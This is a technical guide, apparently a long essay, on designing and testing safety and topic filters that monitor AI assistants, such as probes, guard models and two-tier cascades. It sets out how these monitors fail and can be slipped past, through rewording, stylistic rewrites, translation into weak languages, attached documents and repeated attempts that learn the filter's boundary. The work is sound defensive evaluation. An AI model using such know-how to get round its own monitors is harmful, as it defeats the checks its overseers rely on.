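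They trained several versions on 10,000 artificial conversations and tested them on two small models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most versions had F1 scores between 94% and 98% on finished text. On answers the models wrote, the better versions assigned 90% to 98% of tokens to a topic the prompt had asked for. That test doesn't show whether the probe detected each change of topic at the right word, because nobody had labelled those answers.

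The probes are tiny compared with the models they monitor. The smaller versions had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters and used selected features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Versions that used the raw activations were about as accurate but larger.

A classifier meant to keep an assistant within one domain would need a label for "none of these", which TopicScope lacks. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk into the answers, the probe had to assign them to one of its seven topics, usually general news. Some versions were less confident about the inserted text, but one of the most accurate designs was about equally confident about the insertions and everything else, so an operator couldn't have used its confidence to find them. A cooking assistant's monitor, for example, should have a class for everything outside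 cookery, trained on varied examples.

The operator also has to decide how many flagged tokens should stop an answer. After the researchers removed a topic from an answer, the probe still assigned that topic to between 1% and 4% of the tokens on average, which is 10 to 40 wrongly flagged tokens in an answer of 1,000. Stopping at the first flagged token would interrupt many harmless answers, so it makes more sense to wait for several in a row, even though the customer may then see the first few words of the advice.

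### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an early version of the company's cascade, which covered only biology. The first tier was a topical classifier, and the second was a reasoning model that applied a written taxonomy of threats. The system checked users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers. OpenAI tested the tiers separately. Precision, in the last column, is the share of flags that were correct.

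| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The second row comes from a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

The first tier's low precision does little harm, because a false positive only sends a harmless conversation to the reasoning model. The user waits slightly longer but is not refused. The first tier can therefore have a low threshold and a broad rule, leaving the fine distinctions to the second. Using two tiers is also cheaper than sending everything to the reasoning model. If the reasoning model costs 100 times as much per request as the topical classifier, and 4% of traffic reaches it, the average cost per request is 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 5 units instead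 of 100.

A miss in the first tier is much more serious, because the second tier never sees the text. If *r*₁ is the first tier's recall on harmful text and *r*₂ is the second tier's recall on the harmful text that reaches it, the system's recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂. If *r*₁ is 96% and *r*₂ is 90%, the system catches about 86% of harmful texts. If rewording cuts *r*₁ to 70%, the system can't catch more than 70%, however good the reasoning model in the second tier is. Testing only the reasoning model on reworded text would not reveal this problem.

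To look for such misses, an operator can send a random sample of the unflagged traffic to the reasoning model. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If the first tier misses four of the harmful requests, a sample of 100,000 will almost never contain one of them. But if 300,000 of the day's requests are about biology and the first tier misses 4% of those, a sample of the same size will contain about 120 missed biology requests, mostly innocent ones. That is enough to measure how well the first tier recognises biology in ordinary wording, but not how well it recognises biology that has been deliberately disguised.

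OpenAI later extended the system to cybersecurity and strengthened the first tier for GPT-5.6. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, now have activation classifiers (OpenAI's name for probes) alongside the older topical classifier. The smallest, Luna, has only the topical classifier. On Sol and Terra, a flag from either classifier sends the conversation to the reasoning model, so a harmful text has to get past both. If each missed 10% of harmful texts independently, both would miss 1%. In practice some texts will get past both, but probably fewer than would get past two classifiers that take the text itself as input.

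OpenAI also broke down the recall figures given earlier for GPT-5.6 into requests and answers.

| Subject | Requests | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either the request or the answer, checking requests as well as answers added 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity. The answer check would also have caught nearly every hacking case that the request check caught. OpenAI didn't publish separate figures for the two tiers this time, so outsiders can't tell how much the new probes helped. It did report 93.5% recall on prompts that testers wrote for six new tasks about more advanced biological threats.

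OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and the same kind of probes. Most of the changes were to other parts of the system. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, and on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks it refused 91.5% without filters, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and lets the monitors read more context. It also added a monitor that checks whether the model is exceeding its user's instructions.

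SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra together with its biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. Because the model and its safeguards changed together, these figures don't show whether the filters improved.

### Which kind to use

The table compares the five kinds of filter. The delays come from different computers, so only the large differences mean anything.

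| Kind | Added delay | How to change the rule | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Almost none | Edit the list | A synonym is enough to get past |
| Embedding filter | About 55 milliseconds for Reflex-Guard | Collect examples and retrain a small classifier | Depends on where the embedding model puts the new wording |
| Guard model | About 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2 | Label new data and retrain the model | Similar sentences can get very different scores |
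| General model with a written policy | About 3 seconds for gpt-oss-safeguard | Edit the policy | Probably smaller, because the model can reason about meaning |
| Probe | Very little, because the protected model computes the activations anyway | Collect examples and retrain, and retrain again for each new model | Probably smaller if the protected model understands the new wording |

The last column is the least certain because none of these studies tested all five kinds on the same reworded texts. A probe may catch a disguised request because the model has to work out what the request means before it can give a useful answer, and its activations may then reveal the topic even when the words don't. Mallagundla and Patel note that Anthropic also uses a probe as the low-compute first stage of a larger system.

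A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a supermarket that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have. An embedding filter doesn't need that access, and if the supermarket's cooking assistant already embeds each request so it can search for recipes, the filter can reuse the embedding with almost no extra computation. So the supermarket could use an embedding filter with a low threshold as its first tier and a general model with a written policy as its second. A company that runs its own model and worries about biological weapons has more reason to use a probe and a text classifier in the first tier, because a miss could do far more harm.

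With either design, editing the written policy changes the rule only for text that reaches the second tier. If the supermarket decided to let customers ask about coeliac disease, it could add a sentence to the policy and the change would take effect at once. But adding a sentence to block tax advice would do nothing, because a first tier trained to recognise medical questions would never pass on a question about tax.

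## Testing the filter on reworded text

The usual measure of how rewording affects a filter is the label flip rate, the share of texts whose label changes under at least one rewording that keeps the meaning. Suppose the cooking assistant's filter blocks "How much ibuprofen should I take for a headache?" but allows "My head hurts, so how many ibuprofen tablets do I need?" The first question then counts towards the label flip rate, even if the filter blocks every other rewording.

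### Running the test

The test should start with texts that people have already labelled, about half of them harmless, so that it shows false positives as well as misses. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts from seven collections, roughly half of them harmless. One model flagged 85% of the harmless texts and another missed 54% of the harmful ones. About 100 texts from each collection were enough to rank the models reliably.

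The next step is to generate several rewordings of each text. A language model can write them, but one trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse or distort the texts that matter most. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a workaround in which translation software turns each request into a distant language and back into English. Rewordings from a single tool tend to resemble each other, so it helps to add some that people wrote.

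The next step is to check that each rewording still means the same thing. A rewording that asks only where to store ibuprofen is no longer a request for medical advice, so the filter would be right to change the label. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger had two models from different companies compare each rewording with its original. A person also read the first 580 rewordings, rejecting none and repairing one.

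A test of the filter should score the originals, the rewordings and a control. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's control changed only the spaces in a request, a change no reader would notice. It still changed 12.7% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but none from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without the control, the researchers might have attributed random changes to rewording.

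Finally, testers can calculate the flip rate separately for texts the filter first scored as clearly safe, clearly unsafe or in between. A text whose score moves from 0.48 to 0.52 was always a close call, but a move from 0.1 to 0.9 points to a real fault in the filter. Testers can then use the same scores to set a safety margin.

Anyone publishing a flip rate should say how many rewordings each text had. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a rate per text from a rate per pair. If one of four rewordings changes the label, the text counts as 100% in the rate per text and 25% in the rate per pair. The rate per text also rises with the number of rewordings. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the label, the rate per text is 19% with four rewordings and 64% with 20.

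### Six guard models and ordinary rewordings

Pinneri and Louizos ran a test like this on six open guard models. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. The same model then reworded its answers and checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. They told it to keep the original meaning and tone, so these were ordinary rewordings and not attempts to get past a filter.

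The table gives the percentage of answers whose label changed under at least one rewording. Higher scores again mean safer text, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Guard model | Clearly unsafe (up to 0.25) | In between | Clearly safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
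| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

When reworded, between 36% and 75% of the clearly unsafe answers changed label, compared with fewer than 1% of the clearly safe ones. In a live system, each unsafe answer that changed label would get through, even though the filter had blocked another wording of it with high confidence.

The figures in the first column may be imprecise. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of answers in each band, but the percentages suggest that some bands were small. For example, 35.71% is 5 out of 14, and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. If the first figure does come from 14 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

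The bands are also based on each model's own scores rather than human judgments of harm, so some flips may have corrected false positives. If a model scores most answers as safe, its few low scores may be partly due to how those answers happened to be worded, and almost any rewording would then raise them.

Some rewordings changed the meaning. On a standard set of 1,379 sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted to be close matches. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the true matches. Qwen probably did better on the rewordings, because most of them do match, but it accepted some that didn't. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 on Llama Guard 3 8B, and its supposed equivalent, "Prevent any unauthorized access", scored 0.90. Authorised people can still enter under the second instruction, so a higher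 score may be reasonable.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) offers firmer evidence that changes of style cause errors, because it compares the classifiers' verdicts with human judgments. Rewriting models' answers in a storytelling style barely changed how people judged them, but it raised ShieldGemma's miss rate by 20 percentage points and that of another guard model, WildGuard, by 12. Llama Guard changed less and became slightly stricter. Turning the answers into bullet points made all the classifiers slightly more accurate.

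### Training for equal scores

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give every wording of an answer the same score. For a set of *n* wordings with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they chose a target *p̂* and minimised the average distance from it:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|

This is cheap because it needs no human labels, but without labels the loss doesn't reflect whether the text is harmful. If the target is too high, the model learns to give harmful text a consistently safe score.

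Suppose a model labels scores above 0.5 as safe, and five wordings of one answer score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.55, so training towards the mean would teach the model to label all five safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe. The median, 0.40, counts as unsafe, but it would count as safe if the middle score were slightly above 0.5.

The researchers' own target depends on how the scores are skewed. To check this, they convert each score to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and compare the quartiles. If a few wordings score much higher than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.30. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile, slightly stricter than the median. If a few wordings score much lower than the rest, it is the 75th percentile, which is more lenient than the median.

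Training towards the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it made the models more lenient, and some no longer placed any answers in the clearly unsafe band. Training towards the mean or the median slightly lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human labels. The skew-aware target raised accuracy in five of the six models, for instance from 72.5% to 74.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

A low flip rate on its own doesn't show that a filter works, since a filter that allowed everything would have a flip rate of zero. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about medical images. In 98.5% of cases, the model with the lowest flip rate (1.5%) gave consistent answers that didn't depend on the image.

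### How much the training helped

The main result for Llama Guard 3 8B is that training cut its average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7%. This average gives each band equal weight, however many answers the band contains. The three band rates that Pinneri and Louizos list for the trained model average 27.8%, and they don't explain the difference.

For an operator who blocks at 0.5, the flip rates on either side of that threshold are more relevant. With training, Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate fell only from 59% to 50% among answers it first labelled unsafe, and rose from 0.5% to 1.6% among those it first labelled safe. The other five models improved more on the unsafe side, but four of them also got worse on the safe side. Training changes how many answers fall on each side, so these rates don't show whether the total number of flips went down.

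Band averages can improve even when no label changes. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident scores, divides every log-odds by a constant. It can't move a score across 0.5, yet it cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%. With the constant of 5 used for that model, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, so the middle band filled with answers that had never been close to flipping. Builders should report the flip rate on each side of the threshold they use.

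Pinneri and Louizos say the improvement carries over to styles the models had not seen in training. They tested this with Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. The table shows the percentage of answers whose label changed, before and after training.

| Guard model | Clearly unsafe, before | After | Clearly safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 | 37.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
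| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9 | 27.3 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3 | 16.7 | 49.4 | 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 | 18.2 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

The claim holds for clearly unsafe answers, where the rate fell in all six models, but for clearly safe answers the rate rose in three. Most traffic on an ordinary service is harmless, so those three models might well change more labels in total after training than before. That may be acceptable for a weapons filter, but a supermarket's filter could annoy customers who write in an unusual style.

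The results also depend heavily on the choice of rewordings. Before training, the smaller Granite model changed its label on 0.8% of clearly safe answers under ordinary rewording and on 49% when they were reworded in the new styles.

Consistency training may do less for embedding filters. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports adding it to a classifier that already learned to place texts of the same class close together. Consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. The rewordings were crude, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words, so better ones might have helped.

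Consistency training can be combined with paired examples like those used for CG-Probes, which teach a classifier when scores should differ. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests that share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Together, the two methods would penalise a classifier for reacting to wording and for ignoring meaning.

### Changes in the surrounding text

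Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results look much better than those of Pinneri and Louizos. They tested 19 guards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Such a guard takes the user's request and the agent's work so far and classifies the next action as safe or unsafe. When the researchers reworded the request in English, each general-purpose guard changed its verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than with the control. The increase was 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents.

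This provides little evidence of how a topic filter that reads only the request would perform. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't reword the action under judgment, and in about 60% of cases the agent's notes largely repeated the request. The best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when they removed the request. They also counted verdict flips per pair, which gives lower figures than counting per text.

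Filters that follow a written policy are also sensitive to its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie, in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), reworded policies and had three people confirm that each new version meant the same as the old one. Moving exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front caused the most disruption. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of verdicts that changed was 9.1 percentage points higher than when the identical prompt was rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, changed no more verdicts than it did on a rerun.

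When Weng and colleagues deliberately made the policy more lenient, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The verdicts therefore depended on the policy's content as well as its layout. If the supermarket adds a sentence about coeliac disease to its policy, it should rerun the whole test, including questions unrelated to coeliac disease.

Documents that the assistant fetches may also change a filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. On average, this changed 10.9% of the verdicts of five guard models, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected, with 24% of its verdicts changed. When the guards judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

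One passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and random passages also changed verdicts. About 14% of verdicts on harmless requests changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages seem to make requests look safer, which reduces false alarms on harmless requests but makes the filter miss more harmful ones.

She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards it raised the share of request flips that were errors.

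The simplest solution is to run the filter on the customer's question before the assistant attaches any recipes. The recipes may still contain medical advice, so the assistant should check them separately. Testers should also give the filter input in the same form as the live system will, since results for questions alone may not hold when recipes are attached.

### What happens when someone keeps trying

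Even a filter with a low miss rate can fail against someone who tries many times. If each attempt has an independent chance *m* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a filter misses 2% of reworded texts, a sender who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Stopping the account after five flags lowers that chance to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, because one of the first five attempts must get through. This limit requires the operator to monitor accounts as well as texts. The flags should also expire, because a filter that wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless requests would give a harmless user five flags in about 2,000 requests.

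Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get past a filter than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The table applies the paper's formula to an invented filter, with an average first-attempt miss rate of 2% in every row.

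| How the chance of a miss varies | At least one miss in 50 attempts | If five flags stop the account |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 2% chance | 64% | 10% |
| Most requests have almost no chance, a few have a high one (beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 4.9) | 22% | 7% |
| 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

To predict how often repeated attempts will succeed, a tester has to try each request several times and record the results for each request separately. An average miss rate is not enough. With 100 attempts per request, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

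The other reason, which works against the operator, is that visible blocks help the sender find the boundary, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first. Someone who finds a wording that works can also reuse it or pass it on. None of the rows in the table accounts for this. A fixed list of rewordings can't measure it either, so the test needs people who try to get past the filter and change their approach as they learn.

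## Testing the filter in other languages

A tester can measure the effect of translation in much the same way as that of other rewording. *MrGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model for several languages, reports the share of texts that get the same label in English and in a second language. Subtracting that share from one gives the label flip rate.

Reports that AI is less safe in some language often measure how reliably the protected model refuses harmful requests, not how well the filter catches them. A filter can be weak in a language where the model refuses reliably. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Hindi, while its filter misses 5% in English and 22% in Hindi. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get an answer in English and 2.2% in Hindi, even though a test of the model's refusals alone would make Hindi look safer.

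### How often the model refuses

In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's refusals by translating harmful requests into rare languages, and later work generally expected rare languages to be the weak point. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using 315 requests in 10 languages. They used models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Grok, and varied how random the answers were, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million responses.

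A raw failure rate mixes several causes. The researchers separated them with a method from exam statistics, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. For a given AI model, request and language,

P(safe answer) = σ(*α* [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *θ* is the AI model's general tendency to answer safely, and *δ* is how much that tendency changes in this language. *β* is the difficulty of the request in English, *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language for all requests, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. *α* is how sharply the request separates safer AI models from less safe ones. With *α* = 1, *θ* = 2 and everything else at zero, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If *τ* rises to 1.5, the chance falls to 62%, even though the AI model is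 no less safe in general and the language is no harder in general.

The older belief still fits the GPT models, which often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A separate check found that they rarely seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the question.

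The 22 configurations cover fewer than 22 distinct models. Sixteen are Grok models, and four are DeepSeek models whose overall failure rates were all between 2.9% and 3.0%. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones. The weakest language therefore depends on the model and the test, and a builder can't predict it from how rare a language is.

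The effect of language also varies by request. After allowing for each language's general effect, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The requests with the largest gaps were more often about theft and weapons than about abstract subjects such as discrimination. A filter may have different gaps, but these results are a good reason to test a weapons filter on weapons requests in each language rather than rely on a general safety score.

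### How often the filter recognises the topic

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as filters in 10 African languages. They started from English questions written by doctors, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote one conversation that kept the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then produced versions in the local language.

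The table gives F1 scores for some of the models. PolyGuard is a guard model trained on 17 languages, none of which are among the 10.

| Model | Everything in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
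| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The three models that did best in English lost between 18 and 22 points when everything was in an African language, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 43. Eleven of the 15 models scored higher with an English policy than with a translated one, so an operator whose filter follows a written policy should probably leave it in English.

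PolyGuard's scores are low in every column and barely change from left to right. It applies its own list of harms, whereas the test is whether a conversation broke a particular local policy. In one example, the assistant breaks the policy by telling a Nigerian user that starting a ministry could be lucrative, which few general lists of harms would cover. The drop from left to right within a row is a better measure of the effect of language than a comparison between rows.

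The true drop may be larger, because Abdullahi and colleagues discarded poor translations and excluded an eleventh language, Tumbuka, in which almost no translations were usable. This left only 39 test items in Nyanja, where the models misclassified 44% on average. A single filter that misclassified 44% of 39 items could have a true error rate anywhere from 30% to 59%.

F1 also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are misses or false positives. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers a filter for requests, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) covers one for answers. Both papers report misses and false positives separately on PolyGuardPrompts, a test set of about 1,700 conversations, each in 17 languages. The table gives both rates as percentages for the multilingual versions with 0.8 billion parameters.

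| Language | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ten other European languages | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Arabic | 2.0 | 22.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Thai | 8.7 | 62.7 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Hindi | 5.8 | 68.5 | 22.2 | 12.8 |

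Both filters are weakest in Hindi and Thai. In Hindi, the request filter mainly errs by flagging harmless requests, more than two-thirds of them, while the answer filter mainly errs by missing harmful answers, more than one in five. Their Hindi F1 scores, 66.2 and 64.2, are too similar to reveal this difference. A larger request filter, with 4 billion parameters, still flagged 61% of harmless Hindi requests and missed slightly more harmful ones than the smaller filter did.

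The answer filter probably performs worse than its results suggest, because its makers based some of its training data on mistakes it had made on this test set. Its average miss rate across all 17 languages, 7.5%, is also a poor guide to how much protection it gives. Someone trying to evade the filter can choose the language, so the most important figure is its highest miss rate among the languages the protected model handles well.

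Demirkiran and Ernstberger also translated the requests in their test of guards for AI agents. Translation tended to make small guards miss more harmful actions. With requests in Amharic, the recall of Nemotron Nano 9B fell by 7.4 percentage points, from an already low 54%. The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B kept its recall but blocked 5 percentage points more of the harmless actions. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested only in German, French and Turkish, and showed no significant change. A few requests accounted for much of the drop in performance. For example, translating one about hotels in Paris into Turkish raised the share of steps blocked by a guard called TS-Guard from 12% to 92%.

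### When the script alone raises the score

For an early version of HaloGuard 1.0, the developers translated only the harmful training examples. Because every Chinese example was harmful, the classifier learned to treat Chinese characters as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

The remedy was to translate each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same subject, so that every language appeared with both labels. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, this only partly removed the problem. In the table, the filter flags harmless requests in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean about as often as in English, which suggests that script isn't the main cause of the remaining problem.

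*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the filter's trouble in Hindi and Thai partly to a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 28.7% of the data for Indian languages and 30.1% for South-East Asian ones. But the paper reports smaller shares for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the filter does far better, so the cause is still unclear.

Anyone can quickly check for the shortcut by running about 100 everyday sentences in each script through the filter. The cooking assistant's filter should allow a Hindi question about boiling an egg. If it blocks many sentences like that, its training data probably contained too few harmless examples in Hindi.

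### Translating into English first

A developer with a good English filter can translate each text into English and classify the result. This requires only one classifier, which doesn't need retraining when a language is added. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that detects the language, translates the text and then labels it. The system was 97.2% accurate on an English test set but only 70.4% accurate on 65,000 texts in 132 languages. Translation software has improved since, so a system built today would probably do better.

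Translating requests into English before filtering them adds a delay, and translation errors can make the filter misclassify them. In the requests that Zhang and colleagues used, a translator had mistranslated hot-wiring a car as warming one up. If the same mistake occurred in translating a request into English, the filter would receive a harmless question and let it through.

Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a model that refused in Swahili during the preparation of training data. The software checked only for refusals in English, so it accepted the refusal as a translation and stored it as a harmless example. In a live filter that translates text before classifying it, the same mistake would let the original request through. The filter should therefore check that it has received a translation, and treat a refusal or garbled output as a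 reason to flag the text.

### Training on translated examples

Developers can instead translate the training data before launch, so users don't wait for translation. The HaloGuard 2.0 answer filter was trained on about a million translated and naturally occurring examples in 17 languages, most of the usable part of PolyGuard's training set. Its main training run took less than seven hours on two graphics processors. It reached an F1 score of 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 74.1 for a PolyGuard model about nine times its size. *Opir* (2026) describes even smaller classifiers trained on translations in 23 languages. The smallest are designed to run in under 10 milliseconds.

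Checking the translations is harder than training on them. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a pipeline that translates each example back into English and compares its safety label with the original's. Its developers used Google's translation service partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text. The HaloGuard 1.0 team had a language model check that each harmful request was still harmful after translation. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that the team's other checks had found accurate, so the team turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages with the least reliable translations.

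Adding languages to the training data can also weaken the filter in English. In an early HaloGuard training mixture, harmless translations made up nearly two-thirds of the data, and the filter caught fewer harmful requests in English. The developers then capped the number of examples from each of the other languages.

### Training on a few languages to cover many

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a filter on 13 languages and designed it to work in 100. To choose the 13, they translated the same set of requests into all 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a model already trained on text in those languages. They averaged the embeddings for each language and grouped the 100 averages into eight clusters. They took one or two widely used languages from each cluster and trained the filter on translations of an English dataset with 30,000 examples.

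The larger version of CREST had average F1 scores from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese) on 11 languages outside its training set, compared with 86.3 in English. Training on the target language seems to add little. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. For Assamese, training on the language itself scored slightly higher (84.7 compared with 83.9). The larger version has about 560 million parameters and runs more than 10 times as fast as large guard models.

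These scores may hide false positives. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the smaller version scored 91.5 in Javanese and 80.9 in English. On Aegis 2.0, which also includes harmless texts, it scored 80.2 in Javanese and 84.2 in English. A filter that flags Javanese too readily would produce this pattern, and F1 scores alone can't rule it out. The test sets, like the training data, are machine translations, so the filter may do worse on text written by Javanese speakers.

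A builder who mainly needs to cover one or two languages should probably train the filter on translations into those languages and have speakers check the translations. CREST's method makes more sense for a service whose users write in dozens of languages. Translating text before filtering it is the easiest way to add a language quickly, but the filter's accuracy is then limited by the quality of the translation.

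### Mixed languages and local harms

Many people mix languages within a sentence, as Hindi speakers often do with English. Both HaloGuard filters learned only from texts in a single language. On a set of harmful requests that mix languages, the larger CREST model had an F1 score of 92.5, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard. Since these requests are meant to be harmful, the scores are little help in estimating how often the filters would block an ordinary customer who mixes languages. If a system translates text before filtering it, its language detector may recognise only one of the languages.

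Translated English data also leaves out harms that English speakers rarely write about. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset annotated according to local norms, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, compared with 76.6 for DuoGuard. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated requests that were unusually hard for models in the target language. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as references to the FBI or American social security numbers.

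*IndicGuard* (2026) approaches this more directly, with a dataset for 10 Indian languages that includes a culture-specific category starting from Hindi texts instead of English ones. The supermarket needs similar data. A customer who asks in Hindi how to make turmeric milk for a cold wants both a recipe and a home remedy. The supermarket has to decide whether that counts as medical advice, and a training set translated from English may contain no requests like this.

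### A test plan

The supermarket could test every language that makes up at least 1% of its traffic. A filter for weapons or hacking should be tested in every language in which the protected model gives useful answers, because the sender chooses the language. If that is too many, the tester can pick at least one language for each script, and include some rare languages and some that were absent from the filter's training data.

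For each language, I would suggest roughly these numbers of texts.

| Texts | To block | To allow | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of the same English texts | 300 | 1,000 | Comparing languages |
| Texts by native speakers | 50 | 50 | Finding local subjects that the English set lacks |
| Texts that mix the language with English | 100 | 100 | Finding failures on mixed text |

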